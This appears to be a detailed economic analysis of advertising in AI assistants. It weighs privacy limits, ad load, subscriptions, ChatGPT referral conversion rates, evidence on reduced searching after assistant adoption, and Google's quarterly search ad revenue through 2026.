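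Some of the most revealing details are the hardest for advertisers to use. A person shopping for shoes might mention that they have diabetes, which would interest a company that sells medical footwear. But under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an advertiser would normally need the person's explicit consent to use health data. The same applies to data about religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, all of which people discuss with assistants. In the US, Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

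Privacy also limits what an assistant can share with advertisers. If advertisers bid on each prompt, they may learn what people have typed. Xu and colleagues propose that advertisers bid in advance on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, while the assistant decides which category fits each part of an answer. This protects the user but discards much of the detail, so the assistant would be selling something very like a keyword. A budget airline, for example, would bid the same amount for "airlines" whether the person was booking business class or looking for the cheapest seat.

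Users may reveal less to an assistant that shows ads. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 US users of AI assistants in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation if their assistant introduced ads. They also cite an experiment in which labelling a product as advertising reduced people's trust in the AI, even though they had asked for that product. Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025 and found that 64.6% considered ads in AI answers unacceptable and 4.2% considered them acceptable.

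People may be more tolerant of ads when the alternative is paying. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found in experiments that free ChatGPT users preferred a version with ads to a subscription, while paying subscribers preferred to keep paying. Participants were imagining a version of ChatGPT with ads, so their answers don't show how much they would confide in one.

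### Fewer ads per conversation

An assistant also needs higher prices to make up for showing fewer ads. In the earlier search engine example, each query with ads produced 0.3 paid clicks at $1 per click, or 30 cents. If an assistant shows a single ad and gets 0.1 clicks per conversation, it has to charge $3 per click to earn the same 30 cents. If better targeting only doubles the price to $2, it earns 20 cents. If one conversation replaces three searches with ads, the assistant would have to charge $9 per click to match their revenue.

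An assistant that shows only one ad loses whatever the second, third and fourth would have earned. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports an experiment on this in a large Android app store in Asia. For 66 days, the store randomly assigned more than 5 million users to see between one and six ads at the top of their search results. Revenue per user was 43% higher with six ads than with one, and the second ad added only 16%.

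But with six ads, people installed 5% fewer apps in total, and the share who used search on a given day fell by 2.2%. People also made 3.3% more searches, probably because they had more trouble finding what they wanted, so a rise in searches can be a bad sign. For queries whose ads rarely led to an installation, the extra ads did not increase revenue on average, and sometimes reduced it.

Rashid and Yoganarasimhan then built a system that chose the number of ads for each query from its recent results. It showed 3.1 ads per search on average and earned about as much as always showing five, with 3% more installations. An assistant could likewise show ads only when a conversation turns to buying something. But app-store results are quite different from a conversation, because advertisers there pay for each installation and users expect a list to choose from. The experiment supports the idea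 that a few well-chosen ads can earn most of the available money, but it doesn't show what one ad in a chat is worth.

### Ads or subscriptions

Assistants also have something to lose that most search engines don't, which is subscription revenue. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model an assistant that decides at each query whether to include an ad. Good answers without ads make people more likely to stay and eventually subscribe, while repeated ads drive some of them away. The best policy is to

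show an ad if revenue from the ad now > future revenue lost by showing it

Suppose an ad would bring in 5 cents and the user is worth $60 in future revenue. If the ad raises the chance that the user leaves for good by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss is 6 cents and the ad isn't worth showing. If it raises the chance by half that much, the expected loss is 3 cents and the ad is worth showing. Competition makes ads less attractive because users can easily switch to another assistant. In the paper's simulations, showing many ads earned more at first but left the assistant with fewer users and subscribers, and removing the ads later didn't fully reverse those losses.

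These conclusions assume that ads drive people away. The app-store experiment supports this, although the 2.2% fall in daily use was small compared with the gain in revenue. An assistant whose users rarely leave would show more ads under the same rule.

Ji and colleagues study a company with no competitors that sets the quality, number of ads and price of each plan. Ads can fund useful answers for people who would never subscribe, so free users may gain. But the company makes its middle plans worse, so premium subscribers have a poorer alternative and it can charge them more for the same service. A moderate limit on ads can be better for consumers than either no limit or a ban.

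In their model, when computing gets cheaper, the company also improves its answers and shows fewer ads on some plans. Its total ad revenue can still rise because each remaining ad appears beside a better answer. This is close to Microsoft's prediction. But the model assumes that better answers make ads more valuable, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that existing studies don't directly measure this effect.

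### Do visitors from assistants buy more often?

If conversations identify people who are ready to buy, visitors from assistants should be more likely to buy than other visitors. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) is the largest academic test of this so far. It used Google Analytics records from 973 online shops with combined annual revenue of $20 billion, covering August 2024 to July 2025. The records included about 50,000 purchases by people who had clicked a ChatGPT link and 164 million by people who had come another way. ChatGPT had no ads at the time, so all of its links were unpaid.

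The main analysis covers the last six months and adjusts for differences between shops, devices and months. Visitors from unpaid Google and other search results were 13% more likely to buy than those from ChatGPT. The estimates imply a gap of about 45% for paid search ads, which are the most relevant comparison here. Paid search visitors also brought in $1.95 more revenue per visit than those from ChatGPT. Visitors from paid social media ads, however, were 53% less likely to buy than ChatGPT visitors.

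The gap with unpaid search stopped being statistically significant in several of the alternative analyses. ChatGPT did better on sites that sell complicated products, such as vehicles, finance and business services, where its visitors bought more often than those from unpaid search, though still less often than those from paid search. This result is more worrying for Google than the overall average, because some of its most lucrative queries are about insurance. But the shops may count different kinds of transactions as purchases, which could explain part of the difference.

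ChatGPT's conversion rate rose over the year, but the average order shrank. In most of Kaiser and Schulze's projections, ChatGPT's revenue per visit was still below that of unpaid search 12 months later. Their method credits each sale to the last link the buyer clicked. If someone chose a lamp with ChatGPT and then searched for it on Google, Google got all the credit. The study therefore probably underestimates how much ChatGPT influences purchases, but it gives a fair idea of how clicks from ChatGPT compare with clicks from search.

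Kaiser and Schulze list several 2025 figures from marketing companies that show much larger advantages for assistants. Seer Interactive found a conversion rate of 15.9% for ChatGPT visitors and 1.8% for unpaid search, while ThoughtMetric found rates of 6.7% and 3.9% across 100 websites. Semrush estimated that a visit from an AI assistant was worth 4.4 times as much as one from unpaid search. All three companies sell marketing software or services to businesses that may want more visitors from ChatGPT. Kaiser also has a commercial connection, as an employee of Grips Intelligence, which supplied the data for Kaiser and Schulze's study. However, the study's method is public and its sample is far larger.

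Adobe's figures deserve more weight because they cover over a trillion visits to US retail sites and once showed AI traffic converting worse. Adobe found that visitors from AI tools converted 38% worse than other visitors in March 2025 but 42% better in March 2026 (Chain Store Age). The advantage was 60% in July (Chief Marketer, *AI Delivers High-Value Shoppers to Retailers, New Data Finds*), 90% in September (Sugue, 2026, *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites*) and 72% on Cyber Monday (Southern, 2026, *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic*).

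Adobe's results don't necessarily contradict the academic study. AI visitors converted better in every month from September 2025 to July 2026, a streak that began just after Kaiser and Schulze's data ended. Assistants may have improved, or people may have become better at shopping with them.

But Adobe compares AI visitors with everyone else, including people who arrived from emails and social media, so its figures don't show whether AI visitors buy more often than people who click on search ads. If assistants send more people to shops where most visitors buy something, AI visitors' average conversion rate will also look high, even if they are no more likely than other visitors to buy at any individual shop. This is difficult to check because Adobe would not tell Chief Marketer the underlying conversion rates.

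A high conversion rate may also just mean that people have done their browsing before they click. Someone who compares lamps on Google might visit five shops and buy from one, a conversion rate of 20%. If they compare them in ChatGPT and visit only the shop they buy from, the rate is 100%, but the shops have still sold only one lamp.

The number of visitors matters as well. In Kaiser and Schulze's data, ChatGPT supplied less than 0.2% of visits a year after it began linking to shops, about 200 times fewer than Google's unpaid results. They also cite a 2025 estimate that only 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involved products people could buy. Roughly 20% of Google searches are commercial. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the ChatGPT estimate suggests that an assistant has far fewer chances to show a useful ad than its total usage implies. The traffic is growing quickly, though.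 Visits to US retail sites from AI tools on Cyber Monday were up 91% from a year earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026).

None of these conversion rates separates clicks on ads from clicks on unpaid links. When ChatGPT recommends a shoe and the user clicks the link, the user has reason to think the shoe suits them. An ad below the answer comes without that recommendation, and may be for a shoe that ChatGPT didn't mention. Advertisers could reasonably expect fewer sales from clicks on ads, so even Adobe's best figures don't show that they should pay more for an ad in ChatGPT than for one on Google.

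## Do people search less after they start using assistants?

People who start using an AI assistant tend to search more for a few weeks, but about five months later they search less than they did before. Two studies of US desktop computer use found eventual drops of 22% and 39%. Other changes in people's lives may explain some of the drop, and the strongest test so far detected one only among people who already searched little.

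EMARKETER's point that AI users search more often than other people is correct but misleading. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) found that households that took up an assistant in 2022 and 2023 were already searching more before they did so. They made 32.7 searches a week, while the average household in the same panel made 7.9.

### Households that took up ChatGPT

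Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked households before and after they started using ChatGPT. They used browsing records that the measurement company Comscore collected from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. The records show which pages a household loaded and when, but not what anyone typed into ChatGPT. The researchers kept only the 45,386 households that had loaded at least four web pages every month, to avoid mistaking a household that left Comscore's panel for one that stopped searching. They counted each results page from Google, Bing or Yahoo as one search, even if the user had only reloaded it.

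They counted a household as having adopted ChatGPT from the first of three consecutive weeks in which it used it. Their main comparison covers 1,008 such households. People who never use ChatGPT may differ in many ways from those who do, so the researchers compared each group of adopters with households that would adopt later but hadn't yet. For example, if a household that adopts in December goes from 35 searches a week to 30 by May, while households that won't adopt until June go from 35 to 40, the estimated change is the first household's drop of 5 minus the others' rise of 5, or −10 searches a week.

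| Weeks since adoption | Change in weekly searches | Compared with 35.3 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | +8.8 | +25% |
| 4 to 19 | −5.7 | −16% |
| 20 to 30 | −13.8 | −39% |

The margin of error on the last figure is wide, from a fall of about 13% to a fall of about 65%. The figure also comes mostly from households that adopted assistants before February 2025, because the data end too soon to follow later adopters for that long.

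A bigger problem is that households choose when to adopt. Someone who starts looking for a job in January might start using ChatGPT and search heavily at the same time. When they find a job in May, their searches will fall, and the fall will look like an effect of ChatGPT. If this were common, adopters' searches should already have been rising before they adopted. Shi and colleagues found no sign of that, but a job hunt that began in the same week as ChatGPT use, or just before, would be hard to spot. They therefore report that the fall accompanies adoption, without claiming that ChatGPT caused it.

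The launch of ChatGPT Search, which lets ChatGPT look things up on the web before answering, offers one clue that ChatGPT did play a part. Without this feature, ChatGPT could help with an essay but not with today's flight prices. OpenAI gave it to paying subscribers on 31 October 2024, to free users with an account on 16 December, and to people without an account on 5 February 2025. Households that adopted ChatGPT after 5 February cut their searches by 14.8 a week in weeks 4 to 19 after adoption, while earlier adopters hardly changed how much they searched at the same stage.

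That difference may exaggerate the effect of ChatGPT Search. The researchers could follow few of the later adopters for long, and the average changes as people drop out. Over weeks 0 to 19, the gap between the groups was 12.8 searches a week with everyone available included, but only 7.5 with just the 54 later adopters whom the researchers could follow throughout. The smaller gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers' preferred method also showed the two groups diverging before they adopted.

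### When everyone got ChatGPT Search

The expansion on 5 February also allowed a better test of cause and effect, because OpenAI, rather than the households, chose the date. A job hunt might lead someone to start using ChatGPT in a particular week, but it can't explain why hundreds of existing users gained a new feature on the same day.

Shi and colleagues identified 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account and so gained ChatGPT Search that day. They compared them with 429 households that had used Google's Gemini but never ChatGPT. The Gemini households also used an assistant, but the expansion gave them nothing new. Subtracting one group's change in searches from the other's removes seasonal effects that both groups share, such as searching less in summer. The comparison still assumes that nothing else, such as a change to Gemini, affected the two groups differently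 after February.

Over the next 25 weeks, the ChatGPT households used ChatGPT more but did not detectably change how much they searched. The estimated change was zero, with a margin of error of about 3.7 searches a week either way. This doesn't contradict the 39% fall among adopters, because these households already had ChatGPT. The test measures only the effect of adding the search feature and excludes any searches they had already given up.

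The change differed significantly between light and heavy searchers. Households that had made up to about 18.5 searches a week cut back by 3.7 a week, or 36%. For households that had searched more, the estimate was a rise of 2.9 a week, but the margin of error was more than twice that size.

Light searchers more often used search engines to reach online tools and brands' websites, while heavy searchers more often used them to reach social media and adult sites. ChatGPT can solve an equation that someone might otherwise take to Microsoft Math Solver, or answer a question about an iPhone that would have led to Apple's website, but it can't replace watching a particular YouTube video. This is a sensible explanation, though heavy searchers' habits also vary more from week to week, which makes a fall in their searching harder to detect.

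The 36% figure is less reliable than the study's design. The researchers chose their method and how to split the households after trying alternatives, which raises the risk of a chance result, and they call these findings exploratory. When they compared the later weeks with all 18 weeks before the expansion, instead of just the last one, the fall shrank to 2.8 searches a week, or about 27%, but was still clear.

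The size of the fall is also puzzling. Light searchers' recorded use of ChatGPT rose by only about one session every nine weeks, so each extra session would have had to replace about 34 searches to explain the fall. The true ratio is probably much lower, because the records miss a lot of use by people without accounts and because ChatGPT Search could have made existing sessions more useful. Even so, the high ratio is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact percentage.

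Brand websites matter here because advertisers may well pay for the searches that lead to them. After the expansion, visits from search engines fell by an estimated 27% for brand sites and 46% for tool sites. But with all 18 earlier weeks as the baseline, both estimates shrank to about 10%, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Light searchers' visits to brand sites still fell by 25% with that baseline, but the result was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the chance of a fluke among the ten kinds of website they tested. These figures don't establish that ChatGPT is taking product searches from Google.

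### Why other studies seem to disagree

Padilla and colleagues used the same kind of Comscore data for an earlier period, and also compared adopters with households that adopted later. They found that search eventually falls. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found a short-lived rise and concluded that assistants can complement search. The studies looked at different stages after adoption, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

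| Study | Adopters | When they adopted | Early change in searches | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla and colleagues | 2,041 | December 2022 to December 2023 | +56% in weeks 0 to 2 | −22% from week 20 |
| Gholami and colleagues | 4,394 | August 2023 to January 2024 | Short-lived rise | Not measured after week 12 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1,008 | From late October 2024 | +25% in weeks 0 to 3 | −39% in weeks 20 to 30 |

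Padilla and colleagues found no significant change in searches between weeks 3 and 19, and a decline only from around week 20, which a study that stops at week 12 would miss. Gholami and colleagues found that searches rose at first and then drifted down, but their estimates for weeks 8 to 12 are too noisy to show how far.

Part of the early rise may come from how the researchers define adoption. A household counts as an adopter only if it uses an assistant three weeks in a row, which is more likely when its members are spending a lot of time at the computer. Padilla and colleagues also saw a small increase in visits to email, shopping and news sites in the first three weeks. Gholami and colleagues found that households searched more in weeks when they used assistants more, even after adjusting for email use. This could be because a conversation with an assistant raises new questions, or because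 someone planning a holiday uses both an assistant and a search engine.

The slow decline makes sense if people have to learn what assistants are good at. Padilla and colleagues also take the delay as evidence that adoption causes the decline, since any other cause would have to coincide with adoption and then take five months to reduce searches. That makes coincidence less likely, but the job hunt that starts in January and ends in May would fit this pattern.

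Some of the apparent decline could also come from people moving their searches to phones, because all these Comscore comparisons cover only desktop computers. Padilla and colleagues checked whether adopters also made fewer desktop visits to email, shopping and news sites, and found no significant change. But from week 20 onwards the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a shift to phones, since it is compatible with anything from a large rise to a complete collapse in visits.

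Searches can fall sooner among people who use an assistant every week. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) found that people who used ChatGPT in each of eight consecutive weeks searched less as their use of ChatGPT grew. The finding is based on weekly averages with no comparison group, so the decline could be seasonal.

However much people's searching falls, few stop using search engines completely. Gholami and colleagues also recorded the browsing of 308 volunteers in a study that began in May 2025. Among those who used assistants, only about 8% of browsing sessions included one, and most of these sessions also included a search engine. When people switched from one to the other and didn't switch back, they went from the search engine to the assistant 60% of the time. Some of them may have turned to the assistant because the search had failed, in which case Google still had a chance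 to show an ad.

### How many searches have assistants taken?

A 39% fall in searches among adopters has little effect on total searches if there are few adopters. In the Comscore data, the share of active desktop households that visited ChatGPT in a month rose from 4.6% in October 2024 to a peak of nearly 8% by July 2025. The share that searched on Google stayed near 49%. If 8% of households had searched as much as everyone else and then cut their searches by 39%, total searches would fall by 8% × 39%, or 3.1%.

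Both assumptions are doubtful. The 39% applies to households that used ChatGPT three weeks in a row, and only 1,361 of the panel's 45,386 households (3%) ever did. Occasional users may not have cut back at all. But regular users search more than other people. In Padilla and colleagues' panel, adopters made about 4.1 times as many searches as the average household, so 3% of households could account for about 12% of searches.

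| Who searches less | How much they searched before | Their share of all searches | Fall in total searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users, 3% of households | Same as average | 3% | 1.2% |
| All users, 8% of households | Same as average | 8% | 3.1% |
| Regular users, 3% of households | 4.1 times the average | 12% | 4.8% |
| All users, 8% of households | 4.1 times the average | 33% | 13% |

The third row is the most reasonable, because it applies the 39% only to the kind of household that figure describes and accounts for those households' heavier searching. It suggests that ChatGPT had reduced US desktop searches by about 5% by mid-2025. With Padilla and colleagues' 22% instead of 39%, the estimate would be 2.7%. The margin of error on the 39% alone gives a range of about 1.6% to 8%. All of these figures assume that ChatGPT caused the whole fall in searches among adopters. If something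 else, such as a new job or the end of a project, caused half of it, the effect on total searches would be half as large.

More people use ChatGPT now. If regular users had doubled to 6% of households and nothing else had changed, the fall would be nearly 10%. But people who adopt later may be closer to average searchers, which would make the effect smaller. There is no comparable evidence for phones.

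If searches would have risen by 10% without ChatGPT, losing 5% of them would still leave growth of 4.5%.

### What Apple, Google and OpenAI say

Company statements cover far more people than these panels but include few numbers. In May 2025, Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified at the remedies hearing in the Google antitrust case that searches in Safari, Apple's web browser, had fallen in April for the first time. He attributed the drop to people using AI. Google replied publicly that its total queries were still growing, including queries from Apple's devices.

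Both statements could be true. An iPhone owner can also search in Google's own app or in Chrome, so Safari searches could fall while total Google searches on iPhones rose. Neither company gave a figure that would show whether this happened. Both companies also had an interest in how the court saw the threat from AI. Google pays Apple for searches in Safari, and the court was deciding whether to restrict such payments. Evidence that assistants were already challenging Google made a restriction look less necessary.

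Google made a stronger claim in October 2026, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was driving growth in search queries and that the growth rate was the highest in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the collapse in searching that Gartner forecast. But Pichai didn't give the rate, which could be 5% or 15%.

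Query growth also depends on what Google counts as a query. Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that Pichai said questions in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches. If Google counts each follow-up question in AI Mode as a new query, someone who once made a single search and read three websites might now make four queries. Query growth would then partly reflect a change in how people use Google.

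More queries don't necessarily bring in more money, as Duane Forrester (2026) points out in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow*. Paid clicks rose 8% in the same quarter, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. If queries grew faster than that, Google got fewer paid clicks per query. Some of the new queries may be conversations with Google's own AI that didn't replace any searches advertisers wanted.

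A few days later, Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, said that ChatGPT's volume of "search-like queries" had reached about one-fifth of Google's (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). If all of those queries would otherwise have gone to Google, it would have had 120 queries for every 100 it has now, so it would have lost a sixth of its potential total. That is the upper limit by this count, because people ask ChatGPT some questions they would never have typed into a search engine.

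*Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts a question as a search only if ChatGPT looks on the web to answer it. The count leaves out questions that many people used to type into Google but ChatGPT can answer from memory, such as what a word means. It may also include a request to write a report that needs a few facts from the web. The count can thus understate or overstate what Google has lost. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* also notes that OpenAI did not explain how it compared ChatGPT's search volume with Google's.

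A further weakness is that ChatGPT automatically determines when to search the web. The marketing software company Semrush found that the share of ChatGPT sessions using web search ranged from 15% to 66.3% between October 2024 and February 2026, according to MediaPost's *search fills the gaps for ai chat*. OpenAI could quadruple ChatGPT's search volume by changing the model's settings, even if users asked no more questions than before.

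Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro estimated that ChatGPT had 4.33% of search activity in October 2024, compared with 83.54% for Google and 1.97% for Bing, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT's Search Marketing Share vs Google* (2024). ChatGPT was then about a twentieth of Google's size, compared with the fifth that OpenAI now reports. But Fishkin counted every prompt as a search and left out mobile apps, so the two figures measure different things and give only a rough idea of ChatGPT's growth.

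Ordinary market-share figures are even less useful here. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) puts Google's share of traditional web search at roughly 90%, but that figure compares Google only with Bing and other search engines, not with assistants. If every search engine lost a fifth of its searches to ChatGPT, Google's share would still be roughly 90%.

### Were the lost searches ones that carry ads?

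Padilla and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether the lost searches carried ads, because they could see both people's searches and many of the ads those people's browsers loaded.

| Weekly count per household | Before adoption | Change from week 20 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All searches | 32.7 | −22% | Yes |
| Searches with a question word | 3.8 | −33% | Yes |
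| Long searches | 6.6 | −37% | Yes |
| Searches of one or two words | 5.0 | −29% | Yes |
| Searches for a website's name alone | 0.8 | −30% | No |
| Google search ads loaded | 14.7 | −13% | No |

Padilla and colleagues conclude that people kept searching for websites by name and so kept seeing search ads, which often appear on those searches. UCLA Anderson Review describes them as using search like an address book and no longer to find answers. This would leave Google with many of the searches people make when they are close to buying.

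However, the figures don't show that name searches held up. The estimated fall of 30% is in line with the falls for other kinds of search, and it isn't statistically significant mainly because people make so few of these searches. The best estimate for ads is that people saw somewhat fewer of them in search after adopting an assistant, and that this drop was smaller than the drop in searches. But the margin of error runs from a fall of 39% to a rise of 13%, so ads could have fallen by more than searches did, or not at all.

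The assistants in that study were also poor shopping tools, since most had no access to current information and couldn't link to a shop. People had good reason to keep using Google to compare flights or insurance in 2023, but they have less reason now. The newer Comscore data don't clearly show a change. The falls in visits to brand websites are not robust enough to rely on, and visits from search engines to online marketplaces did not detectably fall.

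What people ask assistants also suggests that most of the lost searches had little commercial value. Gholami and colleagues classified their volunteers' conversations and found that only 3.2% were transactional, meaning that the person wanted to complete an action. About two-thirds sought information, and nearly a third asked the assistant to create something. Some shopping questions may fall outside the 3.2%, because someone asking which kitchen lights are brightest would probably count as seeking information. But that is a question from the early stages of shopping, and a Google search for it might have carried cheap ads or none.

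Google may also get another chance to show an ad after a conversation with an assistant. In Shi and colleagues' data, only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit to another website through a link, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. A session can contain several questions, so the difference per question is probably larger. People who choose a product with ChatGPT may therefore still go through Google to reach the shop. But ChatGPT's figure rose from about 2.6% at the start of the data to a peak of nearly 7%. If assistants get better at sending people straight to a shop, Google will lose more of these later searches.

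The effect on ads can be estimated the same way as the effect on searches. Before adopting ChatGPT, the households in Padilla and colleagues' study loaded about 3.3 times as many Google search ads as the average household. If regular ChatGPT users are 3% of households, they would account for about 10% of all search ads seen on US desktops. A 13% fall in the ads they see would reduce the total by 1.3%, with a margin of error from a 3.9% fall to a 1.3% rise.

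This is a count of ads, not dollars. It also combines the behaviour of people using 2023's assistants with the number of regular users in mid-2025. Assistants have since become more useful for shopping and gained many more users, so the loss today is probably larger. But even a loss three times as big, about 4%, would be easy to miss in a business whose search revenue grew 13% in 2025.

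## What has happened to Google's search advertising revenue since 2023?

Google's search advertising revenue has grown year on year in every quarter since the start of 2023. Growth reached 19% in the first quarter of 2026 but had dropped to 12% by the third, and Alphabet's shares then had their worst day ever. During the sharpest part of the slowdown, clicks on ads grew more slowly, while the average price per click rose slightly faster than before. Because prices kept rising, advertisers probably didn't move their budgets to ChatGPT on a large scale. But Google could have lost clicks either to ChatGPT or to its own AI answers.

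### Fifteen quarters of growth

The table shows Alphabet's reported "Google Search & other" revenue in billions of dollars and its growth from the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 40.36 (+2%) | 46.16 (+14%) | 50.70 (+10%) | 60.4 (+19%) |
| April to June | 42.63 (+5%) | 48.51 (+14%) | 54.19 (+12%) | 63.27 (+17%) |
| July to September | 44.03 (+11%) | 49.39 (+12%) | 56.57 (+15%) | 63.35 (+12%) |
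| October to December | 48.02 (+13%) | 54.03 (+13%) | 63.07 (+17%) | |

The weak start to 2023 had little to do with assistants. Search growth had already fallen from 24% in the first quarter of 2022 to −2% in the last, and ChatGPT came out only on 30 November 2022. Advertisers were cutting back after a pandemic boom in which search revenue had grown by 43% in one year. A strong dollar also reduced the value of Google's foreign sales. In the first quarter of 2023, Alphabet's total revenue grew by 3% in dollars but by 6% at constant exchange rates. Search growth can therefore change by far more than the recent seven points for reasons unrelated to AI.

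Growth then stayed between 11% and 14% for six quarters. It dipped to 10% in early 2025, partly because the first quarter of 2024 had included a leap day. A few weeks after Alphabet reported that figure, Apple's Eddy Cue testified that searches in Safari had fallen, and Alphabet's shares lost about 7% in a day. But search revenue growth sped up in each of the next four quarters.

Google's executives credited AI for much of that acceleration. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), chief business officer Philipp Schindler said that more than 30% of customers' search spending now went through AI Max or Performance Max, campaign types in which Google's AI does much of the targeting. He cited the online marketplace Etsy, whose ads reached 10% more search volume with AI Max, with 15% of those queries new to its business. If other advertisers got the same results, more searches would carry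 ads and more bidders would compete for each one. But Google chose the example, and the extra reach doesn't show how much more Etsy spent. Google also named retail and financial services as the industries behind the quarter's growth, but didn't say how much of their extra spending was due to AI.

The weak dollar also raised reported growth. Alphabet (2025) reported that total revenue grew 16% in the third quarter of 2025, or 15% at constant exchange rates, so currency added about one point. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue grew 22%, or 19% at constant exchange rates, so currency added three points. If search benefited as much as the rest of the company, exchange rates account for about two of the four to five points by which search growth rose between those quarters.

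Google's search revenue growth slowed in the second quarter of 2026 after accelerating for four quarters, as Southern (2026) noted in *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration*. Growth was still 17%, and few people saw the slowdown as a warning. Revenue then rose by only 0.1% between the second and third quarters, compared with 3.3% over the same period in 2023, 1.8% in 2024 and 4.4% in 2025.

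### Fewer extra clicks

In the third quarter, Alphabet's paid clicks rose by 8% and its cost per click by 4%, which together give the reported 12% growth in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). Rijo pointed out that Alphabet left both measures out of its October earnings release and published them in a longer filing.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Paid clicks | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | +19% | about +12% | about +6% |
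| Second quarter | +17% | +13% | +3% |
| Third quarter | +12% | +8% | +4% |
| First nine months | +16% | +11% | +4% |

The click and price figures for the first quarter are estimates calculated from the other rows, and rounding could put either off by a couple of percentage points. Revenue growth appears to have slowed twice, for different reasons. Between the first and second quarters, clicks kept growing at about the same rate but prices rose more slowly. Between the second and third, growth in clicks fell by five percentage points while growth in prices rose by one.

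The second slowdown is too large to be a result of Alphabet rounding its figures to whole percentages. Even if the true figures were 12.5% and 8.5%, growth in clicks would have fallen by four points. Price growth did not fall, even allowing for rounding.

Sundar Pichai said queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, which means they grew at least as fast in the third quarter as in the second. Growth in paid clicks per query must therefore have slowed or turned negative. If queries grew by 10% in both quarters, paid clicks per query went from a rise of 2.7% to a fall of 1.8%. If queries grew by only 6%, paid clicks per query were still rising, but by 1.9% instead of 6.6%. In either case, growth in paid clicks per query dropped by at least four percentage points, and the drop would be larger if query growth sped up between the two quarters.

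This comparison is rough because paid clicks also include clicks on ads in Maps, Gmail and Play that people make without a Google search. If nine-tenths of paid clicks came from search and grew by 7%, while the rest grew by 17%, the total would grow by 8%, and the published figure would overstate growth in search. It would understate that growth if clicks in the other products grew more slowly than search clicks. Google has been changing the ads in some of its other products. Schindler said in April that it was using Gemini to choose more relevant ads for Maps and for Discover, its feed of suggested articles. Alphabet (2025) also warns in a quarterly filing that it expects to keep updating how it counts paid clicks.

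Average prices can also be misleading, because they can rise without any advertiser paying more. Suppose Google sells 50 clicks at 50 cents and 50 at $1.50, for an average of $1. If AI answers remove 20 of the cheap clicks, revenue falls from $100 to $90 but the average price rises to about $1.13. The 4% rise in cost per click could therefore come from a loss of cheap clicks while prices stayed flat. Google can also adjust its auctions to raise prices, as it did before assistants existed.

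### Which explanations fit

Executives, investors and academics have blamed the slowdown on several causes, and each should affect queries, clicks and prices differently. The table shows the effects to expect if each were the main one.

| Explanation | Growth in queries | Growth in paid clicks | Growth in cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| A less helpful exchange rate | Unchanged | Unchanged | Slower |
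| Advertisers move budgets to ChatGPT | Unchanged | Little changed | Slower |
| Users move to ChatGPT | Slower | Slower | Little changed |
| Users move to AI Mode | Faster | Slower | Uncertain |
| Reported, second to third quarter | Same or faster | Slower | Slightly faster |

Exchange rates affect how many dollars Google earns per click abroad but not the number of clicks, so they can't directly explain the drop in click growth from 13% to 8%. They are a much more plausible explanation for the smaller slowdown earlier in the year, when growth in the price per click fell by about three points after a quarter in which currency had added three points to Alphabet's total growth.

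Search revenue grew by 15% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 12% in the second, so growth in the third quarter of 2026 is measured against a stronger quarter. Comparing each quarter with the one two years earlier reduces this problem. On that basis, search revenue grew by 31% in the first quarter of 2026, 30% in the second and 28% in the third, a much gentler slowdown than the one-year comparison shows.

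If two-year growth had stayed at its second-quarter level, third-quarter revenue would have been $64.4 billion, and headline growth would still have dropped from 17% to about 14%. The stronger quarter a year earlier therefore explains about three points of the five-point drop. Actual revenue was about $1.1 billion below that level, which accounts for the other two points. If revenue had instead risen from the second quarter to the third by its average increase over the previous three years, the shortfall would be $1.9 billion. The slowdown is therefore real, but roughly half the size of the drop in headline growth, or a little more.

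An analyst on the October call asked why revenue growth was slowing although queries were rising. Google's Schindler gave several reasons, including that people were using AI Mode more and it earns less than traditional search, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026). AI Mode has about 1 billion monthly users, so even a modest difference in earnings could matter. Forrester considers all but one of Google's reasons temporary.

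Schindler's answer deserves weight because Google can measure what each kind of search earns and had little to gain from telling investors that its new product earns less. The figures also fit his answer, since AI Mode would increase queries and reduce clicks per query. But Schindler did not quantify the effect. His explanation was also better for Google than losing users to ChatGPT would have been, because Google can try to sell more ads later to users it still has.

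The timing alone can't show how AI Mode affected search revenue. Google opened AI Mode to all US users in May 2025, and search revenue growth then accelerated for most of a year before it slowed, so AI Mode could have contributed to either change. On the first quarter's earnings call, Pichai credited it with the acceleration, saying that people loved AI Mode and AI Overviews and were coming back to Search more.

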